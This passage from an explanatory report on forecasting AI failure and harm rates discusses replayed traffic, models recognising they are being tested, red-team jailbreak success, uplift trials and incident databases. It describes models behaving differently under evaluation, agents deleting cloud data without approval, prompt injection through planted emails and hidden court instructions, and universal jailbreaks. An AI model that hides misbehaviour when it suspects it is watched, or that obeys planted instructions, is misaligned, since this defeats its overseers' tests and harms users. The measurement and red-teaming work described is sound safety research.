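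The largest errors came mostly from simulating the environment imperfectly. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating answers with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. This diagnosis is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But developers can replay new traffic only after release, so only later launches can show whether the fix worked.

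Changes in traffic were a smaller problem, at least between such similar models. Failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The researchers therefore suspect that they should have used only the newest conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation.

### When a model recognises the test

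*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure it in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

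| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
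| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across the traditional tests, the copy correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of records, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The 5.4% for real traffic consists of false alarms, many caused by people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. The copy could not tell replayed conversations from real ones.

If a model always recognises a test, the test can measure only how often the model fails when it recognises one. If GPT-5.2 fails in 1% of such tests, its failure rate in situations it doesn't take for tests could be 1% or much higher. OpenAI's alignment researchers report that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on some models. A model may also fail more often in tests than in ordinary use, because it takes the setting for a toy environment and is careless.

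The near-100% figures come from asking a copy of the model directly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider, while it works, whether it is being tested, and a model that does notice may still behave as usual. The figures therefore don't show that the test results are wrong, or by how much. A forecast can also be poor even when replayed traffic matches real traffic, as the 21-fold error for calculator hacking shows.

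The match between test results and ordinary use may also not last. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last comparison is rough because, as OpenAI notes, several models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

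This check removes only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion. Transformer, a news publication about AI, pointed out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured. In its own tests of Astra, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

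### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent also reads files, runs programs and sends messages. To replay last month's tasks, the company behind the invented email assistant would need each mailbox as it was at the time, and it could not let an untested model send real emails. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

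- the record of the original task, so that identical requests could get identical results;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands;
- a collection of past tool requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A model based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

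This is good evidence that the simulations look realistic, but only to that judge. The researchers had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, though they also strengthened the judge's instructions. When OpenAI used the method for Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42.6%. Realism also does not guarantee accurate failure rates. Williams and colleagues checked accuracy by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real records. They also forecast the rates for GPT-5.5, but did not report how accurate those forecasts were. Forecasting for a new model is harder, because the record of the original task is less useful when the new model works differently.

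More capable models may be harder to convince that a test scenario is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had Anthropic's models compare invented test scenarios with 50 real records. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged the invented scenario more realistic 46.9% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did so 14.1% of the time. Revising the scenarios in response to criticism raised the figure for Opus to 27.1%.

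Simulations can also be useful without giving an accurate failure rate. Nubank, a bank with about 140 million customers, tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before release. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), batches of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed faults such as failed tool calls. The bank values the simulations for guiding development and doesn't need them to match real use exactly. It still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

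### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their forecasts. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would do worse on a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing.

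The weakest results were for failures that involve tools or longer tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so a few extreme misses may explain the higher figure. Weaker results for these failures are plausible in any case, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages.

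Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error modestly for misalignment, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty. The larger increase is expected, because concealed uncertainty depends on what the model had worked out before it answered.

WildChat also lets researchers compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers are unsure whether both methods measure serious misalignment or mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. Neither ranking gives a failure rate for the other companies' products, because nobody has compared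 WildChat results with those companies' private logs.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The measured rates do not apply to any of these settings where people behave differently. The simulation also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it misses failures that build up as a user and a new model respond to each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

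The grader is a more serious weakness because it judged both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the measured outcome perfectly even though both are half the true rate. False alarms also matter, as they did in the red-team test. One per 10,000 harmless answers would add about 10 failures per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate of several categories. The step-five comparison shows that the procedure gives consistent results before and after release, but trusting the absolute rates requires separate checks of the grader. To detect dishonesty, the grader also needs the model's written reasoning to be readable and complete. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models.

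If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people will ask for it, but a sample of past conversations will contain few or no such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from closely related models, are no evidence that the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

All the evidence so far on how well replays predict failure rates comes from the developer, OpenAI, which designed the method, supplied the conversations, graded the answers with its own model and compared the results with data that nobody else can see. But it registered its forecasts publicly and disclosed its mistakes, including one whose correction weakened its main claim. As of early October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the validation, which would require another developer's logs. Press coverage has been less careful than the paper. The Decoder's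 *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure without mentioning that the simulation did no better overall than the previous model's rates.

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. To estimate these, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as importance sampling does with risky answers.

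For the invented email assistant, a replay reveals little about planted emails. If 2,400 of its 120 million yearly tasks involve one, a random sample of 200,000 tasks will contain about four. Even the old version, which obeyed about 2% of planted emails, would have a 92% chance of obeying none of them. The replay could give a good estimate of everyday mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person. For planted emails, the company has to go back to weighting and multiply the 2% from its tests by the share of tasks that involve a planted email, which is 1 in 50,000. This gives 4 obeyed emails per 10 million tasks, or 48 a year. That share can change, because attackers decide how many emails to plant.

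## From successful attacks in tests to harm by real attackers

The forecast of 48 obeyed emails a year for the invented assistant holds only if attackers keep planting the same kinds of email in the same numbers. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, change what they send to make a chatbot fail. They choose the most valuable targets, repeat and share whatever works, and try something else when the company blocks them.

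The result can change a great deal when attackers switch templates. The curve fitted to the first red-team test implies that about one template in 50 succeeds at least 20% of the time. If attackers all switch to a template that succeeds 20% of the time, the same 2,400 planted emails will lead to about 480 obeyed instructions instead of 48. Their success may also attract more attackers. If the company then blocks the template, the rate may fall below the original 2% until somebody finds a new one. None of these changes can be predicted from shares of past traffic.

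### What an estimate needs besides the success rate

A simple model of the harm that attackers cause in a year is

harm events = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate per attempt × chance that the remaining steps succeed

A red team's attack success rate is evidence only about the third factor, and only for attackers about as skilled as the red team. The number of attackers depends on how many people want to cause the harm and think of using AI for it. The number of attempts depends on how much effort and money each one takes and on the risk of getting caught. The steps between a successful attack and actual harm vary greatly from one harm to another. After the invented assistant obeys a planted email, the filter still has to miss the message the assistant sends, and that message has to contain private data. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon still has to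 buy materials, do the work by hand and avoid the police.

An estimate of added harm also has to account for what attackers would do without the system. *Uplift* is how much the AI system increases an attacker's success, number of attempts or damage. Suppose 100 criminals without AI make ten attempts a year each and succeed 2% of the time, causing 20 harm events. With AI, 120 criminals make 15 attempts each and succeed 3% of the time, causing 54. There are 2.7 times as many harm events, although the success rate is only 1.5 times as high. An experiment that gives AI to a fixed group of people and counts their successes would miss the increase that comes from more criminals making more attempts.

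Without a particular AI system, an attacker might use another one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore need to wait only a few months for similar help. This means a single product can provide little uplift even when AI as a whole provides a lot.

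### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about malicious use into three stages. Goldstein worked at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red-teaming by people or software | A failed attempt may mean that the testers missed something |
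| Performance | How well does it do this, compared with other tools? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Results may not carry over to real attackers |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Company monitoring, journalism, incident databases | Many cases stay hidden |

At the plausibility stage, one successful attack is enough. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a near miss, because better prompts, tools or extra training might turn it into a success after release. They suggest a safety margin to allow for this, but there is no standard way to set its size.

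The performance stage needs a comparison with what people can do without the AI system. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers, but the exercise did not test whether the students could have found as much with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results. Researchers can sometimes test performance in a natural setting, as in a field experiment that sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This shows that someone could fake public opinion in this way, but the experiment did not test whether anyone does.

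To assess observed use, Goldstein and Sastry ask who misuses the system, for what purpose, and how often. The answers can surprise analysts. In the 1980s, American officials feared the Soviet Union would use published encryption code to break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

Plausibility tests show whether the success rate in the formula above is greater than zero, and performance tests show how high it is and how much of it is uplift. Observed use is the main evidence on the number of attackers and attempts. The framework has no rule for turning these three kinds of evidence into a probability.

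### Why tests can be too high or too low

An attack's success rate overstates the danger if the answers it obtains are of little use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, in May 2024 AISI got four language models to comply with 90% to 100% of harmful requests by repeating simple attacks five times. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that models in early 2024 succeeded at just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, so an attacker who got past the safeguards gained very little help. The report also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

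Tests can also understate the danger, because attackers may have more time or better tools. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools, and raised the model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version matched the older version's performance while generating about 13% as much text. A criminal group with several months could improve its software further.

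A single test can overestimate risk in some ways and underestimate it in others. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168.

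Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons why the result may overstate the threat to real companies. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup mistake gave the model a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. However, AISI described the results as a minimum and said that better software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the model would help a human attacker, so the 12 out of 12 result is evidence only of what the model can do alone.

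### Differences in ability

A red team's skill affects its success rate. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, using language models as both attackers and targets. They measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They removed the attackers' tendency to refuse and tested more than 500 attacker–target pairs drawn from 27 models. Each attacker used two published methods to pursue 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal.

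Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often. Against a given target, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a share p between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. The typical target in their data follows the line

log-odds of success = 1.5 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.7

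They assume that a skilled human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. The table uses their formula to compare that red-teamer with a weaker attacker who would score 70%.

| Target's exam score | Tester at 89.8% succeeds | Attacker at 70% succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 18% |
| 89.8% | 33% | 6% |
| 95% | 14% | 2% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The tester's result is about three times too high for the weaker attacker when the target scores 80% and about seven times too high when it scores 99%, so a company cannot correct for this with one fixed factor.

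The formula shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size. An exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking, and scores in the social sciences predicted success better than scores in science and technology, perhaps because persuasion matters. Panfilov and colleagues also left three early Llama models out of the general trend, because those models were much harder to break than expected from their scores. And unlike the attackers in these tests, a person who finds a trick that works for one goal will try it on the next.

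Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. AISI's data give this only limited support. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work developers put into safeguards. Differences in method help reconcile the two findings. AISI compared models from different developers, whose safeguards vary widely, while Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions and fitted a separate curve to each. Panfilov and colleagues also found that heavy safety training kept some models robust against much stronger attackers.

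Real attackers with little skill can have a strong open-weight model write their attacks, so the release of a better open model makes existing products easier to attack. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing those products again after each such release.

### Effort to first success

By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tested. If testers always succeed in the end, a success rate cannot distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. AISI therefore also reports how long its experts needed. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took them 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The experts used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model, but had to develop a new attack for the later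 one.

The time also varies by type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI says its testers needed about five hours for biological misuse on one model, and that other kinds of harm usually take them much less time. In spring 2026, the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The six hours for cyber misuse and the seven for biological misuse come from different models and harms, so they do not show that safeguards got weaker.

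An analyst can compare the effort an attack takes with the effort attackers are willing to make. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Suppose a novice would need 70 hours on average, and their chance of succeeding in the next hour is the same however long they have already tried. A novice who gives up after ten hours has a 13% chance of succeeding (1 − e^(−10/70)). If the average were 7 hours, the chance would be 76%.

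However, each published time is a single result and depends partly on luck. If the chance of success is the same every hour, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two models' average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than that assumption implies, but AISI would have to repeat the test with several independent teams to find out how much less.

A more basic problem is that only the first attacker has to find the jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours developing a universal jailbreak and publishes it, others can copy it in minutes. The number of successful attackers then depends on how fast the jailbreak spreads and how fast the developer blocks it. A developer can fix a closed model on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

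### A laboratory trial with novices

The best way to test whether a model's answers help people do something difficult is to give the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

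The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign of a large uplift in completing the work, but with only nine successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed,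 a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that access helps at all was about 86%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with enough successes. Access could still double the chance of success, but multiplying it by much more than 2.6 looks unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

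Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with language models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

One of AISI's studies found a much larger effect among novices who only had to write a laboratory plan. Access to a language model multiplied their odds of writing a feasible one by 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds exaggerate the difference in success rates when success is common. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the language-model group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the rate. Even so, the two studies suggest that much of the advantage in writing plans disappears when novices do the laboratory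 work.

The trial does not show how much later models would help novices, partly because the participants failed for different reasons. The language models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which better models may fix. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that novices also need to see how the manual work is done. Later models should help much more if wrong answers were the main obstacle, but they may not if it was a lack of manual skill. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was available for only about the last 12 sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

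The participants also differ from real attackers. They could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. A person with some training would be better at spotting the model's wrong answers and could gain more from the right ones. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. It supplied a working laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Estimating real harm requires further evidence on all of these points, and only experts can supply some of it.

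### Misuse that developers detect

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic published reports in 2025 and 2026 on people they had caught misusing their models. A confirmed case shows that someone with harmful intentions chose the system for a particular purpose, which no red team can show. It can also reveal uses that nobody had thought to test.

The number of reported cases is a poor estimate of how often misuse happens. If a company catches 20 groups of attackers in a year, the true number is about 40 if it detects half of all groups and about 400 if it detects one in twenty. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no outside party had verified whether companies catch particular kinds of misuse. A rise in reported cases may also mean only that the company has improved its monitoring.

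The cases that companies miss probably differ from those they find. Suppose 100 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use a model, and the company detects 30% of the unskilled ones but only 3% of the skilled ones. It will find 30 unskilled attackers and three skilled ones. A reader of its report could conclude that skilled attackers make up 9% of the total, when they make up half. Collecting more cases in the same way would not correct this error.

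A developer cannot monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. When people use a model on the developer's own service, the developer can see what they asked for, but often not whether they went on to cause harm or could have managed without the model. News reports have similar gaps. Engadget reports that an "AI-powered" hack in late 2026 took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, but does not say what the AI did.

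A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers misuse its service from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the monitoring team, although real attackers may hide better than the testers. The estimate would help the company interpret a report of no cases. If the company detects 10% of a certain kind of misuse and finds none in a year, the rule of three implies that up to about 30 cases could still have occurred.

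## Estimating from past incidents

The earlier version of the hypothetical email assistant leaked private data three times in 40 million tasks. Unlike a red-team result, this count measures leaks in ordinary use. It already reflects how many emails real attackers planted and how well the assistant and its filter handled them, so the company can estimate the leak rate without estimating the probability of each step that leads to a leak.

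### Turning a count into a rate

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Three leaks in 40 million tasks is a rate of 0.075 per million tasks. At that rate, we would expect 9 leaks in a year with 120 million tasks.

Three is a small count, and with different luck the same assistant might have leaked once or six times. If leaks happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k leaks is

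P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The 95% interval for λ runs from 0.62, where the chance of three or more leaks is 2.5%, to 8.77, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. The coming year has three times the exposure, so the range is about 2 to 26 leaks a year.

This range is for the long-run average. Even if the average were exactly 9, the number in a single year would still vary, falling between 4 and 15 about 96% of the time. The estimate of the average is more precise, relative to its size, when there are more events to count. With three leaks, the upper end of the range is 2.9 times the central figure. With ten it would be 1.8 times, and with a hundred 1.2 times. A safer system has fewer failures to count, so the estimate of its failure rate has a larger relative uncertainty.

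The leaks also have to be independent. If one attacker caused all three in an afternoon with the same planted email, the company has seen only one event. It should then expect about three such attacks a year, with a range from about 0.1 to 17, and estimate separately how many leaks each attack causes.

The company can count only the leaks that somebody noticed. If that was half of them, the true number was about six, and the central projection is 18 a year. Doubling both ends of the range gives about 4 to 53, but this assumes the share noticed is known exactly. The company could estimate that share by staging 20 leaks. If its staff caught ten, the 95% interval for the share would run from 27% to 73%, which would put the central projection anywhere from 12 to 33 a year.

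### What the public databases count

Outsiders without a company's logs usually turn to public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit project launched in 2020, gives each event a number and attaches news reports and other documents to it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed just over 750 incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gave the latest incident number as 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

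Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm to someone or something, and at least one source that supports the account. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

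A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event could qualify if a customer of the invented assistant noticed a leaking message and stopped it in time, but normally not if the assistant's own filter stopped it. The database is therefore a poor source for estimating how often a safeguard was needed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service groups each day's news articles into events, and language models sort the events that involve AI. An *incident* is an event in which AI led to harm, and a *hazard* is one in which it plausibly could. The page gives two different figures for the number of entries this produces, about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

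Two saved copies of OECD's monitor, *AIM*, from mid-September 2026 show totals of about 17,600 and 17,000. These totals include hazards, which made up half of the 16 newest entries in one copy. One of these hazards was a warning about job cuts from the head of an Australian bank. Another was a disagreement between an investor and a programmer about whether AI would halve the price of Bitcoin. OECD also counted as an incident a story of job losses that its own classifier described as unverified and anonymous.

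According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no incidents of its own. The severity ratings would help an analyst who has defined a harm event with a threshold, but severity is hard to judge from news reports. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the language models matched the experts' agreed ratings more closely than the experts had matched each other. With only ten incidents, this mainly shows that the reports leave a lot to interpretation.

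### Why more reports need not mean more risk

The number of entries a database gains in a year is roughly

entries = exposure × harm rate × share noticed × share published × entries per event

Suppose that, compared with last year, people use AI systems twice as much, the press reports 1.5 times as large a share of the harms it could report, and each reported harm leads to 1.2 times as many database entries. The database will grow 3.6 times as fast even though the risk per use has not changed. If the risk per use had halved, the database would still grow 1.8 times as fast.

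None of the three collections records exposure, meaning how much the AI systems were used. The batch of incidents that Atherton describes includes at least six involving Waymo, a driverless taxi company, but not the number of miles its taxis drove. OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits, so it is no better than a raw count for estimating incidents per use.

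Incident counts depend heavily on what journalists and editors choose to look at. Going by its running numbers, the AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. The 36% increase in the last quarter partly reflects how incidents were found. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and worked back through the local press. Other entries describe incidents from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm happens.

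The database also depends heavily on a few people. According to the AI Incident Database, Atherton alone had contributed 902 new incidents by mid-2026, more than half of the total, and the next largest source was 156 anonymous submissions. A change in one editor's working hours could look like a trend in incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for CSET, adds that reliance on journalism favours events that attract attention or fit a current debate. The recorded mix of incidents may therefore differ from the real one, so comparing types of harm is no more reliable than comparing years.

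Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD's monitor than for the AI Incident Database, whose editors attach later articles to the original incident. The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to become separate events. In September 2026 it had two entries, both dated the 12th, for the same call by heads of AI companies to slow down development. Both counted as hazards because the call had not caused harm.

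A single entry can also cover many harms. One incident in the AI Incident Database covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake. The OECD has one entry for a romance scam in Taiwan with over 20,000 victims. An analyst who is counting defrauded people would undercount the victims of this scam by a factor of more than 20,000 if they counted the entry as one person.

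The rules for inclusion change too. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older sorting software with language models, and it has been reprocessing earlier entries with the new method. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive and adds rules as new cases come up. The October 2026 version of its guide explicitly allows separate entries for a campaign and a single event within it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating its counts for past years. Counts for recent years are therefore less complete than those for older ones, so a trend that looks flat in today's figures may later turn into a rise.

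Finally, many harms do not appear on any incident list. A customer may not know that an assistant sent their bank statement to a stranger, and a company that does know may settle the matter quietly. Hoffmann points out that some harms, such as the effect of relying on AI for schoolwork, have no separate events to record. Adjusting the number of entries cannot account for these harms.

The collections remain useful for finding scenarios. An analyst drawing an event tree for the invented assistant would find, in the AI Incident Database, a court petition in Brazil that reportedly contained hidden instructions for the court's AI system, and could ask whether customers receive similar documents. The data can also be used to study press coverage. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks how their shares of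 coverage change. This is a fair use of the data because the paper presents its results as a description of press coverage.

### Three ways to improve the count

The simplest improvement is for companies to publish exposure data, such as the number of tasks their systems carry out each month. Dividing the number of events by exposure gives a true rate only if both cover the same products and period. Exposure also has to be measured in a unit that tracks the risk. If the invented assistant's customers start using it for short reminders that involve no incoming mail, tasks may double while the number of planted emails stays the same. The leak rate per task would then halve without making anyone safer.

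Compulsory reporting deals with harms that companies know about and would otherwise keep quiet. It depends on companies noticing the harm and obeying the rule, and on the reporting threshold staying the same. Reports will jump in the rule's first year even if the risk hasn't changed. A company that searches hard for leaks will also look worse than one that doesn't search at all, unless the regulator checks how well each searches.

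The third method estimates how many incidents are missing from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database has 60 leaks by email assistants, another has 40, and 12 are in both. The second database contains 12 of the 60 leaks in the first, or 20%. If its 40 leaks are also 20% of all leaks, the total is 200. The two databases together contain 88 different leaks, so 112 would be missing from both.

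This method works if appearing on one list does not affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other, if every incident is about equally easy to find, and if the analyst matches the entries correctly. AI incident databases don't meet the first two conditions. Suppose there were 500 leaks, newspapers covered 100 of them, and both databases draw only on newspapers. If one database finds 60 of the 100 and the other finds 40, they will share about 24. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of leaks in the newspapers. It misses the other 400 because they could not appear in either database.

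Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the analyst recognised only 12 of the 24 shared leaks because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate would double to 200. The two errors can partly cancel, so the estimate may look sensible even when both are present.

The existing collections are badly suited to this method. The MIT tracker copies its entries from the AI Incident Database, so the two overlap completely, and the OECD's monitor relies on news reports, as the database does. A better second list would draw on a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or complaints to a data protection authority. The OECD plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. TIME reports that researchers are working with the AI Incident Database on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance, which also misses cases because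 some patients never see a doctor.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis come close to the ideal case. Their operators know how many miles the cars have driven, and the American road safety regulator has required them to report crashes since 2021. Police records of ordinary crashes give a comparison rate for human drivers.

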